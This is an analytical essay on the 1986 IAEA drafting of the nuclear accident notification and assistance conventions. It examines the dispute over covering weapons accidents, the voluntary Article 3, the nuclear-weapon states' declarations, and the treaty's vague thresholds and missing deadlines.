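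A draft from the agency's staff had an advantage over a government's draft, because no delegation had to defend or defeat it. The United States had had its own proposal on assistance since 1981, and an American draft in the summer of 1986 would have invited a Soviet reply. The staff had their own interest in the treaties, though, since both gave the agency new work. Delegations also revised the drafts. Argentina's expert recalled in August that one paragraph of Article 5 had started out as a good-faith clause, under which states would use the information they received to protect public health and not for political or commercial ends. It ended up as a clause on confidentiality.

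Governments could also comment before the meeting, and at least one did. Denmark set out its views on a notification agreement in a memorandum, which the agency circulated to all its members before the Board met in June, five weeks before the experts arrived. In August Denmark's expert supported the draft, although he said that it did not reflect all of his government's views.

The Board's other important decision was to ask, on 13 June, for a special session of the General Conference, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Agenda* (1986). The Director General gave notice that the session would open on 24 September. The agenda note said the Conference "may" have two draft agreements before it for adoption, and a separate IAEA notice suggested that governments authorize their delegates to adopt such agreements. More than a month before the drafters met, the agency had therefore arranged a session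 at which two treaties could be adopted.

The Conference's rules of procedure required a special session to open within 90 days of the Board's request, but this one opened after 103 days. For administrative and practical reasons, the Board had chosen to hold it immediately before the regular yearly session, which began on 29 September. The delegates suspended the rule in the first minutes of the special session.

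A deadline puts pressure on negotiators only if missing it would hurt them. Without agreed drafts, ministers trying to reassure the public would have come to Vienna after the worst accident in the history of nuclear power with nothing to adopt on the subject. The experts also had to finish well before 24 September, because the Board had to see the texts first and governments needed time to study them.

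### Twenty-six days in Vienna

The "governmental experts" were negotiators, not independent scientists. They worked under instructions, which could change overnight. The American expert told the final plenary of the IAEA meeting that until the previous day he had been under orders to oppose any mention, explicit or implied, of activities associated with nuclear weapons.

The meeting elected L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, the Dutch ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, as its chairman. The vice-chairmen came from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany, so the officers included diplomats from both sides of the Cold War and from the developing world. All five nuclear-weapon states took part. Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own seat in the agency, sent experts, as did the Soviet Union. The ten organisations included the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization,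 whose fields mattered for deciding what a useful warning should contain.

The experts divided the work among three groups. Working Group A had the most disputed question, the scope of the duty to notify. Working Group C handled clauses common to both treaties, such as the one on reservations, and on the last day it proposed corrections to make the wording of the two texts consistent. Working Group B presumably handled much of the rest. This division kept a dispute about which accidents to report from holding up the clauses on customs duties for foreign rescue teams.

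Working in parallel also led to inconsistencies, which Argentina's expert pointed out on the last day. He said that the same people had written both drafts but had not treated "nuclear accident" the same way in each, and that the notification draft also departed from the definitions in the agency's own safety publications. He expected these differences to cause problems later. Working Group C could correct a preamble on the final afternoon, but it could not reopen Article 1.

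The meeting worked on a single text for each treaty, one on notification (document GE/8) and one on assistance (GE/9). Both were in their third revision by 13 August, and the experts approved corrected versions on 15 August. If each bloc had tabled its own treaty, the experts would have had to merge the texts before they could discuss the substance. Instead, a delegation that wanted a change had to propose wording and win the others over, and whatever nobody challenged stayed in. Italy, for example, introduced an amendment on scope early in the meeting. When that failed, it proposed a narrower one with Austria and Switzerland.

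The IAEA's published volume of documents covers the opening and the final plenary but contains no minutes of the working groups. Most of what is known about the bargaining therefore comes from statements the experts made on the last afternoon, knowing that the Board would read them. These statements are reliable evidence of what governments wanted on the record, but weaker evidence of who conceded what, and when.

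They do allow a reconstruction of the last two days. On 14 August the experts resolved a problem Luxembourg had raised, with help from the chairman of Working Group C. That evening the chairman of Working Group A reported that his group had not settled the scope of the notification treaty. The next morning several experts, including Iran's, asked van Gorkom to try once more, encouraged by the solution he had found for Luxembourg. He and the chairman of Working Group A consulted the experts who had made proposals on scope, then the experts from the nuclear-weapon states. They came back with what is now Article 3, on voluntary notification. Working Group C met the same morning and settled the question of reservations.

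The final plenary ran from 4.30 to 6.25 p.m. The experts accepted the new article and a set of editorial corrections, heard closing statements from 36 delegations and approved both treaties. They could do this quickly because van Gorkom had already settled the last dispute in private with the few delegations that could have blocked a text.

### Ways around disagreement

The drafters left some differences unresolved after four weeks but found ways to accommodate them, so a delegation could lose an argument without stopping the meeting.

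Van Gorkom put nothing to a vote in the final plenary. The American expert acknowledged that many delegations, although not a large majority, wanted the treaty to take some account of releases from nuclear weapons. A majority vote could have added that to the draft, but nuclear-weapon states could still have refused to sign.

Instead, van Gorkom invited the experts to make any statement they wished before he asked for approval, and he attached the minutes to his report to the Board. Italy's expert said that he could not join any consensus on the scope of the notification treaty, and that Italy would reserve its position until the special session. But he did not object when van Gorkom then asked whether the experts were ready to approve the two drafts, so the group could report to the Board that it had adopted both by consensus.

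Some delegations recorded wishes in the minutes that the others had refused. West Germany would have liked the preambles to state that all states have a responsibility to carry out nuclear activities in a way that protects health and the environment. Others recorded how they would read an unclear phrase. The notification treaty requires a state to give the accident's "exact location where appropriate", and Canada's expert stated that "where appropriate" qualified only "exact", which would mean that a state must always give some location. Lawyers may consult such minutes when a treaty's wording is ambiguous, but one government's reading does not bind the others.

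Governments could also use the minutes to record promises that were not in the treaty. Spain's expert had repeatedly said that his country would not join the notification treaty if its proposals failed. He gave way, explaining that he did so because of what the nuclear-weapon states had just said about accidents not covered by Article 1.

At the experts' request, five proposals on scope that had failed in Working Group A went to the Board as an annex. One of them had sizeable support, from Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain. The Board later sent the annex to the General Conference with the drafts. The proposals had no legal effect, but the delegations behind them could show their governments that they had argued for them, and ministers could see which alternatives the experts had considered.

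Reservations could have caused another long argument. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or modify the effect of a provision for itself. Treaties often contain an article that forbids reservations or lists the ones allowed, and negotiators must agree on the list. Working Group C recommended having no such article, and the plenary accepted this without discussion.

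Egypt's expert explained that, under general treaty law, when a treaty does not mention reservations, a state may make only those compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. He expected difficulties because the parties would have to agree on what that object and purpose was. At the same meeting, Indonesia's expert said that if his government joined, it would enter a reservation against compulsory dispute settlement.

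Indonesia did not strictly need one, because both treaties let a state join without accepting certain provisions if it makes an opt-out declaration. These provisions include the procedures for compulsory arbitration and for taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. In the assistance treaty, states can also opt out of the main rules on immunities and on claims for damage. France's expert reserved the right to make such declarations under both treaties, and Malaysia's noted that the option existed for the articles that had caused his government difficulty. Since states could already opt out of the clauses most likely to put them off, the experts had less need to bargain over a general rule.

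The drafters were similarly careful about the IAEA's own obligations. The notification treaty states what the agency "shall" do when it receives a warning, but in the assistance treaty's article on the agency's functions, the parties only "request" the agency to carry them out. Egypt's expert found this unusual in an international convention. He accepted that the agency could not be bound without a decision by its own governing bodies, but he would have liked a sentence requiring it to tell the parties what it decided. Without that sentence, the parties would have to rely on the Board. Van Gorkom said he hoped the Board would give the Director General the necessary powers when it endorsed the drafts.

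They also left aside the question of money. Sweden's expert warned that the conventions would give the agency more responsibilities and work, for which it would need strong support from its members. Belgium's expert thought that applying them should not require additional resources, and the American and Brazilian experts welcomed the fact that the drafts carried no extra cost. All four could accept the same text because it did not mention the agency's budget.

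The experts also referred technical questions elsewhere. The Swiss expert asked for the Board to have the agency work with the World Health Organization to clarify "radiological safety significance" in concrete and uniform terms. The Canadian and Portuguese experts also wanted the term or the threshold clarified, and the Austrian expert wanted a definition soon after adoption. In his closing statement, van Gorkom called standardising terminology and measurements a high priority. He suggested that some proposals on thresholds, and on nuclear plants in border areas, needed further study in the IAEA or another forum. None of these requests obliged anyone to finish the work, and once the treaty existed, the states that wanted a precise threshold had less bargaining power than in August.

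Before closing the meeting, van Gorkom asked the experts to restrict access to the two texts until the Board received them. Governments then had 38 days to study the drafts before the Board met on 22 September.

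## Which accidents had to be reported, and why was that the hardest question?

When van Gorkom made his last attempt at an agreement on the morning of 15 August, delegations still disagreed about whether the duty to warn should extend to nuclear weapons, in cases such as a warhead that burned in an air crash or an underground test that leaked radioactive gas. No delegation disputed that a state should report a serious accident at a power station if the fallout might reach its neighbours.

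### The case for covering everything

Most delegations wanted full-scope notification, a duty to report every nuclear accident with possible effects abroad, whatever its source. Experts differed on how large the majority was. In the IAEA's record of the final plenary, Australia's expert spoke of "most other delegations", while the American expert would not call it a large majority. At least sixteen of the 36 delegations that made closing statements had sponsored a full-scope text or said they would have preferred a wider duty than the one they got. They included India, Iran, Iraq and Egypt, but also Japan, Sweden, Finland, Austria, Ireland and two nuclear-weapon states, France and China.

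They argued mainly that fallout does the same harm whether it comes from a reactor or a warhead. Austria's expert said that the public would care little about the source of an accident once it faced the effects. Malaysia's expert thought the treaty required very little, only a notification and some information to help neighbours take precautions.

India's expert answered two arguments for leaving nuclear weapons out of the reporting duty. The first was that foolproof precautions made accidents with weapons very unlikely. He replied that the nuclear-weapon states would then have virtually nothing to report and no reason to refuse the duty. The second was national security, which he also found unconvincing because other countries needed only an immediate notification.

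His first reply is hard to fault. The second is weaker, because the draft also required follow-up details, such as the facility involved and the composition of the release. These are ordinary engineering data for a power station, but for a weapon they might reveal to a rival where a government kept its warheads and something about what they contained.

The demand for full scope was also partly an argument about disarmament. Iran's expert had proposed that the preambles of both treaties express regret at the spread of nuclear arsenals and at the radioactive material that weapons tests were still releasing. Iraq's expert said the difficulty could have been avoided if states had agreed on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits its parties to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, at the review conferences of 1980 or 1985. Sweden and Finland repeated their call for a complete ban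 on tests in their closing statements. Even a nuclear-weapon state that could have accepted reporting accidents therefore had reason to be wary of a clause that others valued as a criticism of its arsenal.

### What the United States opposed

The United States was willing to include military reactors. Its expert wanted the treaty to concentrate on reactors and fuel-cycle plants because, he said, they clearly posed the greatest risk to health and the environment. He noted wide support in Working Group A for covering all of them, wherever they were and whatever their purpose. His government did not consider weapons and weapons tests a large enough hazard to justify the treaty's "detailed undertakings". He had also given national security reasons several times, but he did not repeat them on the last day. Neither side's closing statement gave figures on how often weapons accidents happened or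 how far the contamination had spread, so the claim about hazard is hard to judge.

He had also told the meeting several times that, as a matter of national policy, the United States would voluntarily report all accidents that had or might have effects across a border. So his government objected to being obliged to tell other countries about a weapons accident, not to their learning of one.

The US government changed its position very late. Until 14 August, its expert was instructed to oppose any mention of weapons activities, explicit or implied. By the following afternoon, the government had examined the exact wording of Article 3 and authorised him to accept it. He cited other governments' strong views and the value of adopting the treaty by consensus, and he thought that some recognition of other accidents in the text might reassure world opinion. He called the change a major concession.

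At the special session in September, India's delegate, Raja Ramanna, gave a blunter account of the resistance. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987), he said it appeared that opposition from the defence services of certain countries, which he did not name, had kept weapons out of the treaty.

### The second objector

The United States was not the only country to oppose full-scope coverage. Iran's expert said that "two countries" had opposed it, first when he proposed a text that named weapons and again when he backed one that did not. Australia's expert said that only three nuclear-weapon states had at first joined most other delegations in favouring the broadest possible coverage, and that the other two had since moved a long way towards that position. Neither expert named the two countries.

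The United States was one of the two countries, according to its own expert. France had co-sponsored a full-scope text, and China's expert said that he had consistently advocated one. If both experts meant the same two countries, the other was either the Soviet Union or the United Kingdom, but the IAEA's record does not show which.

The British expert said that Article 3 was fully in line with a position she had frequently outlined, so her government was content with voluntary notification and had presumably not been pressing for a compulsory one. The Soviet expert said that acceptance of the draft had created the conditions for his country to report weapons accidents, and van Gorkom thanked him for his co-operation in reaching an agreement. The thanks could mean that the Soviet Union had given something up too, or they could be ordinary courtesy. The evidence points slightly more towards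 the United Kingdom, but it is thin.

### From a duty to a permission

The supporters of full scope asked for less and less as the meeting neared its end, as four of the five proposals that van Gorkom passed on to the Board show. The fifth, from Austria, Italy and Switzerland, was mainly about how serious an accident had to be before states had to report it.

By his own account, Iran's expert began with the most explicit version of Article 1, which applied to any nuclear incident in any facility or activity, "including nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon tests", if the release could be significant for other states. After a long discussion, he agreed to support a text that left out those words.

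On 11 August, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain submitted a text that applied to any nuclear accident or radiological emergency on a state's territory, or in any activity under its jurisdiction or control. It contained no list of facilities and never mentioned weapons, but the word "any" covered weapons too. Leaving out the word "weapons" did not satisfy the United States, because its delegation's instructions ruled out implied coverage as well. The text also covered releases that were significant only in areas outside every country's control, such as the high seas, whereas the adopted treaty covers a release only if it could be significant for another state.

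On 13 August Mexico submitted a fallback that kept the closed list of facilities and added that, for accidents not on the list, the parties would "agree not to act in a manner contrary to the objectives and purposes" of the treaty. India's expert described the same wording as his own delegation's proposal, supported by Argentina, France, Iran, Iraq, Mexico, Spain and Turkey. He did not name Greece or Japan, which had backed the text of 11 August.

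The Mexican clause did not require any reporting. But the treaty was meant to get information to countries at risk as early as possible, so a government that kept silent about a dangerous weapons accident could have been accused of breaking it. This was again implied coverage, which American instructions still forbade.

On 14 August, Spain proposed a new text that no longer made notification compulsory for every accident. The treaty would apply to accidents involving a state's facilities or activities, and to any other accident that a state notified "as it deems appropriate" to protect its interests and public health. Spain's expert called this text more liberal than his first because it let the nuclear powers decide how to notify some accidents. Austria's expert said he basically agreed with the ideas behind it.

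Article 3, which the experts accepted the next day, resembles the Spanish text but differs in its effect. Under Spain's wording, a state that chose to report a weapons accident would have brought it under the treaty, and would then presumably have had to send follow-up information and answer questions from affected countries. Article 3 leaves the accident outside the treaty. States' duties to supply details and respond to requests for consultation, and the IAEA's duty to pass on the warning, apply only to notifications under Article 2, which covers only the kinds of accident in Article 1. A government can therefore send a one-line message about a weapons accident and have no further duties.

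Supporters of full coverage could have blocked a consensus, just as the nuclear-weapon states could have refused to sign. Iran's expert had threatened to block the draft, but he withdrew the threat on the last day, hoping that the convention would be a first step towards full coverage.

### What the closed list covers

The settlement of 15 August combined the list in Article 1, the new Article 3, and promises from the nuclear-weapon states.

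Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which makes no distinction between civil and military reactors, or between reactors on land, at sea and in orbit. The treaty therefore applies to reactors that make plutonium for bombs and reactors that power submarines. The Dutch expert said he read it as covering an accident with a reactor in space, even though international law had not fixed a boundary between air space and outer space. The article also lists "any" fuel-cycle facility and "any" facility for managing radioactive waste, so it includes plants that reprocess fuel for military use.

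The list covers only certain uses of radioisotopes, so a radioisotope in military equipment on the ground does not obviously qualify. A factory that assembles warheads does not obviously qualify either, unless a court classified the material in a warhead as nuclear fuel.

Austria's expert said that the draft "expressly" included all military facilities and activities except weapons and weapons tests. "Expressly" is an overstatement, because the word "military" does not appear in Article 1. The article covers military facilities and activities through the words "any" and "wherever located", which defence ministries probably found easier to accept.

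Several delegations thought this part of the settlement was a breakthrough. The Swiss expert said the drafts were the first to provide multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities and activities. Australia's expert agreed that legal obligations covering both civil and military facilities would be unique in a multilateral treaty. He argued that anything less would have been indefensible, because the conventions only built on what international law already required of good neighbours.

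The Swiss and Australian experts had good reason to be pleased, because the five nuclear-weapon states accepted a binding duty to report accidents at some of their most secret installations. In August the United States did not treat this as a sacrifice. A submarine reactor is no less sensitive than many weapons sites, so secrecy alone does not explain why governments agreed to report accidents at one but not the other. The type of accident may have mattered more. A reactor accident can release radioactive material for days and send it far abroad, as Chernobyl had just done, and the American expert based his distinction on the size of the risk.

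France's expert said that, in accordance with the spirit of the treaty, a state implicitly reserved the right to withhold information if disclosing it might endanger its national security. This reading could weaken the duty to report, even for military reactors. The text contains no such exception, though it does allow a state to send information in confidence. No other expert answered him in the final plenary.

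His statement may also explain why France could support full scope while the United States could not. A government can more easily accept a wide duty if it believes it may suspend it when security requires. The Americans appear to have read the text more literally, and so wanted it to be narrower.

### What Article 3 adds

The words "may notify" in Article 3 add almost nothing in law, because a government can warn its neighbours without a treaty, so the article's value was political. Luxembourg's expert was pleased that the draft did not exclude weapons and tests, but regretted that reporting accidents involving them was not obligatory. The United States could accept the article precisely because such reporting was voluntary.

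India was the harshest critic. Its expert said the meeting was recommending treaties with "congenital defects", which would let some countries get away with what they wanted while the rest of the world had to conform to a new discipline. The closed list covers nearly everything that could cause a serious accident in a country without nuclear weapons, but it leaves out the weapons themselves. Although the treaty's wording is the same for every party, this omission favours the five nuclear-weapon states.

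Ramanna repeated the objection at the special session and hoped the situation was temporary. But India did not obstruct the consensus in August or September. Both times, its delegates explained that they should not lose the good by insisting on the best.

Japan's expert hoped that governments would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation. The word "may" does not support that reading, but he based his hope on a belief that every state engaged in nuclear activity was obliged to inform others of accidents that might affect them. Australia's expert went further, citing Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration on the environment, under which states must ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. He also cited a duty to notify under customary international law, the rules that states accept as binding through general practice. He thought that leaving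 these rules out of the treaty did not weaken them.

If Australia was right, a state has to report a weapons accident that threatens its neighbours even if the 1986 treaty does not cover it. But no other expert developed the argument in the final plenary, and a year earlier the American State Department had listed whether such a duty existed as an open legal question. Australia put the point on record when it signed the convention, by drawing attention to the part of its speech at the special session that dealt with customary law.

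### What the nuclear-weapon states promised

Several delegations accepted Article 3 only because of the promises that came with it. Spain's expert said so on the last day. Sweden's expert, who had accepted the omission of weapons with the greatest reluctance, hoped that all five governments would make formal declarations. Van Gorkom appealed to the five to use the special session to confirm that they would notify voluntarily, subject only to considerations of national security, the exception that France had claimed.

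The resident diplomats in Vienna counted on these declarations. Their draft of the session's final document was dated 19 September, five days before the session opened, and it already took note of declarations by "several States" that they were ready to report accidents outside Article 1. The IAEA circulated this draft to the delegates.

The table shows what each of the five governments said and, judging by the declarations the IAEA had on file at the end of 1996, whether it attached its promise to the treaty.

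| State | Position during the drafting | What it said about accidents outside Article 1 | Attached to the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed any mention of weapons until 14 August | In August: would voluntarily report all accidents with actual or possible effects across borders, as a matter of national policy | No |
| Soviet Union | Unclear | In August: was prepared to report accidents with nuclear weapons or nuclear explosions if the effects abroad might be significant | No |
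| United Kingdom | Favoured voluntary notification | In September: would "in practice" report accidents to military facilities or equipment with the consequences described in Article 1 | Yes, in 1986 and 1990 |
| France | Co-sponsored full scope | In August: regretted the limited scope and claimed a right to withhold information for national security | No |
| China | Advocated full scope | In September: would voluntarily report other accidents that might have radiological effects across borders | No, but confirmed in a separate note |

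The British promise is the best documented. The energy secretary made it in his speech to the special session on 24 September, and the United Kingdom repeated it in writing when it signed the convention two days later and when it ratified in February 1990.

China's promise of voluntary notification became firmer in stages. On 15 August its expert said that he would recommend a declaration to his government. On 24 September the head of its delegation, Jiang Xinxiong, told the special session that China would give voluntary notification, and two days later he signed the convention. In a note dated 24 November, China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) affirmed the commitment to the Director General, who keeps the treaty's official records.

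For the other three governments, the declarations on file describe their promises only second-hand. When Egypt ratified the notification treaty in 1988, it said it viewed Articles 1 and 2 in light of official declarations by all five nuclear-weapon states. According to Egypt, the five had declared themselves ready to voluntarily notify the IAEA and affected states of any accident outside Article 1 that might have radiological consequences across borders. Sri Lanka used almost the same words about Article 1 when it joined in 1991.

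France's promise is the least clear. In his closing statement in August, France's expert did not offer to report weapons accidents, and Sweden's expert left France off his list of governments that had made such announcements. Ireland's expert nevertheless said that all five nuclear-weapon states had indicated their willingness to do so, and Egypt and Sri Lanka later counted France among them too.

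The promises also differed in what they covered. The British one applied only if an accident met the threshold in Article 1, and the Soviet expert set a similar condition. The American and Chinese promises required only effects across a border, which on paper is a lower threshold than the treaty's. Only the Soviet expert mentioned nuclear explosions as well as accidents with weapons. The mention of explosions matters because a test is deliberate, so a government could argue that a leak from one was not an accident. Iran had named tests in its proposal, and Sweden's expert had wanted a clear obligation to report releases from them.

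### What a declaration binds a state to

A government can bind itself in international law by a public statement, without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Court's test was whether the government had intended to be bound. It said such statements should be read narrowly when they limit a state's freedom to act.

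The promises of 1986 do poorly on that test. The American and Chinese governments described their notifications as voluntary, and the United States added that they were a matter of national policy. Britain described what it "would in practice" do. The Soviet expert said only that his country was prepared to proceed in this way. None used the language of obligation, and all made their promises alongside an article that uses the word "may". Iraq's expert thought that some nuclear-weapon states had declared an intention to treat notification as an obligation, but their recorded statements do not go that far.

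India read more into the promises. When it signed on 29 September, it complained about the scope of the treaty but said it was joining in view of the "solemn assurance" of the five nuclear-weapon states that they undertook to notify all accidents. It said its policy was to give public declarations of state policy the same validity as other international commitments, and repeated this when it ratified in 1988. But India's policy could not bind the states that had made the declarations. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and China had also promised less than India described, since each had limited its promise to accidents with effects abroad.

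India's declaration does put political pressure on the five. If one of them hid a weapons accident, India could point to its 1986 statement that it had joined relying on their word. Egypt and Sri Lanka could do the same. Governments that want to be believed in later negotiations therefore have some reason not to hide an accident.

Legal enforcement would be much harder. The convention lets a party take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but the United States, the Soviet Union, France and China all opted out of those procedures. The United Kingdom and its neighbour Ireland did not, so a dispute between them over the convention's meaning could in principle reach a court. Ireland would still have to show that Britain had broken the treaty, and Britain's promise to report weapons accidents refers to an article that imposes no obligation.

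A voluntary promise is also easier to abandon. A state leaving the convention has to give written notice and remains bound for another year. The five governments attached no notice period to their promises, which, as national policy, can change with the government.

Some states still found the arrangement unsatisfactory after the convention had entered into force. When Saudi Arabia joined in 1989, it said that states should have to report every accident, civil or military, including those involving weapons and tests. Mauritius, which also joined, regretted in 1992 that the convention did not cover emergencies from military activities involving nuclear weapons, whose effects across borders would be "equally injurious".

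## What else was left vague or left out of the duty to notify?

All the delegations agreed that a state should report a serious accident at a power station, but the treaty lets that state decide whether its accident is serious enough to report. Several delegations wanted a trigger that left less to the state's judgement, but did not get one. The treaty also sets no time limit in hours for reporting, gives nobody the power to check a government's account, and places no duty on the countries where the fallout lands.

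### Who decides whether an accident counts

When something goes wrong at a listed facility, the duty to notify depends on four conditions in Article 1.

| Condition | How certain it has to be | What the treaty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| There is an accident | It has happened | What counts as an accident |
| Radioactive material escapes | It "occurs or is likely to occur" | How likely is likely enough |
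| The release crosses into another state | It "has resulted or may result" | How remote a possibility still counts |
| The release matters there | It "could be of radiological safety significance" | What level is significant, and by whose standards |

An escape of radioactive material has to be likely, but it only has to be possible that the material will cross a border and matter in another country. This makes the duty broad on paper. Chernobyl's fallout had travelled as far as Belgium, so a large release from a badly damaged reactor almost anywhere "may" reach another country.

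But according to the IAEA's record of the final plenary, the Dutch expert pointed out that the government that had the accident would itself judge, at least at first, both what was significant and how likely it was that another state would really be affected. Other states could dispute its judgement only once they knew there had been an accident.

The meanings of "accident" and "transboundary" were also uncertain. In a 1989 commentary on the conventions that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reprinted, the lawyer Berthold Moser defined an accident as something that takes effect suddenly or within a very short time. By that definition, a tank that leaked slowly into a border river for years might not count. Australia's expert read the word more broadly, to include terrorist attacks and sabotage. He also saw no common understanding of "transboundary", whose meaning the drafters had left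 to future practice. The Dutch expert noted that a release could affect another state without crossing a boundary in the legal sense, for example if a nuclear-powered ship leaked in a foreign port.

The phrase "radiological safety significance" caused the most concern. The Swiss expert said that after Chernobyl, European governments had interpreted the principles and limits of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, the expert body that recommends dose limits, in very different ways. He expected them to differ just as much over the new phrase. Article 1 refers to significance "for another State", which suggests that the standards of the country at risk should count, but the country that has the accident assesses the significance. Suppose one country bans the sale of milk at a contamination level its neighbour considers harmless. The neighbour could have an accident, apply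 its own limits in good faith, and give no warning of fallout that would force the first country to destroy its milk.

Australia's expert wanted governments to read all these terms liberally, with a presumption in favour of notifying. Italy's expert went further and argued that the duty should last until it was clear that an accident would not affect other states. The words "may result" could support much the same rule, but he objected that a government would have to notify only if it judged that the accident would both have effects across a border and be significant there.

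### An evacuation while the wind blows inland

Suppose a reactor 100 km from a border loses its cooling. The authorities expect a release and evacuate everyone within 10 km. The wind is blowing away from the border, and forecasters expect it to continue for two days.

If an accident at a facility listed in the adopted text made a release likely, a cautious official would notify the neighbouring country at once, because forecasts can be wrong and the treaty requires only that the release "may" cross the border. A less cautious official would rely on the forecast and conclude that nothing was going to cross. He could add that any material that did cross would be too diluted to be significant. He could defend his silence without falsifying any measurements. If the wind turned early, the neighbouring country might be warned only after the plume was on its way.

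On 14 August, the day before the experts finished, Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a different Article 1. Their text also covered an accident that had "resulted in the implementation of emergency measures by that State to protect its population". In the imagined case, the duty would arise when the authorities ordered the evacuation, regardless of the wind. The government could hardly deny that the condition was met, because thousands of people would have seen the evacuation. Its neighbour would have up to two days to staff its measuring stations and decide what to tell farmers. The Swiss expert's main argument was that states exposed to "the vagaries of the weather" needed time to mobilise equipment and warning systems.

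He slightly overstated the problem when he described the draft's threshold as actual releases into the affected state, since the draft also covered possible releases. But the proposal had an advantage over the adopted text because, like the planning-zone rule in the 1985 guidelines, it relied on an event instead of a forecast. It would also have worked at any distance from a border.

The proposal also had faults. Its conditions were joined by "or", so, read literally, it covered every accidental release, even a harmless spill inside a laboratory. Its sponsors probably did not intend this, and better drafting could have fixed it. Tying notification to domestic measures could also give a government a reason to delay an evacuation, because ordering one would oblige it to tell other countries about the accident. The proposal partly guarded against this by keeping possible effects abroad as a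 separate trigger, so a government that put off an evacuation could still have a duty to notify.

Italy's earlier amendment was broader still and would have required a state to report any accident that caused a significant release, whether or not the effects crossed a border. The experts adopted neither text.

The Dutch expert believed that the adopted text achieved much of what the three states wanted. He argued that if an accident set off an extensive response outside the site under the country's own regulations, that alone made the accident important enough to count as one that might affect other states. He would have preferred Article 1 to say this explicitly, to make the test more objective, but the discussions at the meeting satisfied him that the article included an "implicit understanding" to that effect. On his reading, the government in the imagined case would have to notify its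 neighbour when it ordered the evacuation.

The evidence against his reading is stronger than the evidence for it, although nobody contradicted him in the final plenary and the presumption that Australia favoured also supports him. The experts had an explicit version in front of them and did not adopt it, and a government that wanted to stay silent could cite that in its defence. Italy evidently did not rely on such an understanding either. Its expert refused to join a consensus on the treaty's scope because the duty still depended on the judgement of the state with the accident. The Swiss expert accepted the compromise but reserved the right to return to the threshold later.

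### No deadline and no checks

Article 2 requires a state to notify "forthwith" and to send details "promptly", but it does not specify whether the time runs from the accident itself, from when the plant's managers understand it, or from when ministers conclude that the conditions in Article 1 are met. A government could therefore plead, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl, that it had failed to grasp the scale of the accident, and claim that it had notified others as soon as it understood.

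None of the experts asked for a time limit in hours in their closing statements. One reason to avoid a limit is that governments given 24 hours might take all 24. Another is that the first message needs to contain so little that a government can send it within minutes. But without a limit, nobody can show that a message was late just from the time it was sent.

The route of a notification can also delay it. A government may send it through the IAEA instead of directly to the countries at risk, though Moser advised governments to use both routes in urgent cases. The treaty does not specify a means of transmission.

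The treaty does not provide for inspections, and it gives states only a limited right to have their questions answered. Article 6 requires a state that is already providing information under Article 2 to respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable", to an affected party's request for further information or consultations. If a country detects fallout and suspects a neighbour that has reported nothing, Article 6 gives it no right to an answer. Moser pointed out that an affected country outside the treaty has no right to ask, even if it is a member of the IAEA.

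The suspicious country could start a formal dispute, but it would have to wait a year after asking for consultations before it could insist on arbitration or take the case to the International Court of Justice. If the two sides could not agree on how to organise an arbitration, it would have to wait another six months before asking for someone to appoint the arbitrators. That is far too slow for an emergency, and many states opted out of these procedures.

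Article 8 is the only provision on setting up independent monitoring. It lets a party without nuclear activities ask the IAEA to study and help establish a radiation monitoring system, but only if the party borders a country that has an active nuclear programme and has not joined the treaty. It does not cover a party whose neighbour has joined but fails to report an accident.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to report every three years on how they carry out their obligations, and the other parties review the reports at a meeting. Such reviews suit a permanent duty to run reactors safely better than a duty to notify, which may not arise for decades. But the parties to the 1986 treaty could have used them to check one another's contact points, communication lines and arrangements for deciding when to notify.

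### Measurements from the countries downwind

Argentina's expert complained that the meeting had dropped a "vital" article. It would have required affected states to send the IAEA their own measurements of contamination, for the agency to pass on to other affected states. Governments could then have followed the cloud and taken precautions in time. By his account, the experts dropped the article because of a legal argument that information on one accident from two sources would overlap.

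The American expert was pleased that the treaty made one state responsible for reporting, the one that would know most about the accident and how it was developing. He thought that vague or multiple responsibilities could cause confusion or controversy in a crisis.

His argument is sound for events inside the reactor but much weaker for the fallout, because a government cannot measure contamination on another country's territory. In April 1986 Sweden's monitoring stations revealed the accident to the rest of the world, yet the treaty does not require a country in Sweden's position to share its readings. The IAEA could have reduced the risk of confusion by labelling each set of measurements with its source.

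Argentina's expert found a smaller gap in Article 4. The IAEA must pass the first warning to any state that is or may be affected, but it has to give the follow-up details only to parties, IAEA members and relevant international organisations that ask for them. An affected country that was neither a party nor a member might therefore learn of an accident without receiving the details it needed to protect its people. The state with the accident is still supposed to get the details to that country, but if it sent them only to the IAEA, Article 4 would not oblige the IAEA to forward them.

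### Information sent in confidence

Under Article 5, a government can ask recipients to keep follow-up information confidential, such as the size and composition of a release. This rule does not cover the first notification, which the IAEA has to pass on, so a government cannot use it to keep the accident itself secret.

Confidentiality can still make the follow-up information less useful. A health ministry might know from confidential data that a cloud contained a lot of radioactive iodine but be unable to explain publicly why it was banning milk. The Swiss expert had hoped governments could use such data to reassure people, but they could hardly do so if the data were confidential. The American expert added that the United States would protect confidential information "in accordance with national law". In practice, a government sending sensitive data would be relying on the laws of each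 country that received them.

France's claim that a state may withhold information for the sake of national security would go much further than sending it in confidence, since neighbours can at least use confidential data to plan. The claim also seems largely unnecessary, because the treaty requires only information relevant to minimising the radiological consequences in other states, which would exclude most military secrets. The drafters presumably knew that some of the remaining information would be sensitive, since they let states send it in confidence. That suggests they meant states to protect sensitive information rather than withhold it.

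### How governments later defined the threshold

The European Community went furthest. In December 1987 its Council of Ministers adopted Decision 87/600/Euratom, which obliges a member state to notify the others likely to be affected when it decides to take widespread measures to protect the public in a radiological emergency. This is close to the trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed sixteen months earlier. Member states that receive such information must also report the radioactivity their own stations measure, as Argentina had wanted. The decision bound Italy and the Netherlands, but not Austria and Switzerland, which were outside the Community.

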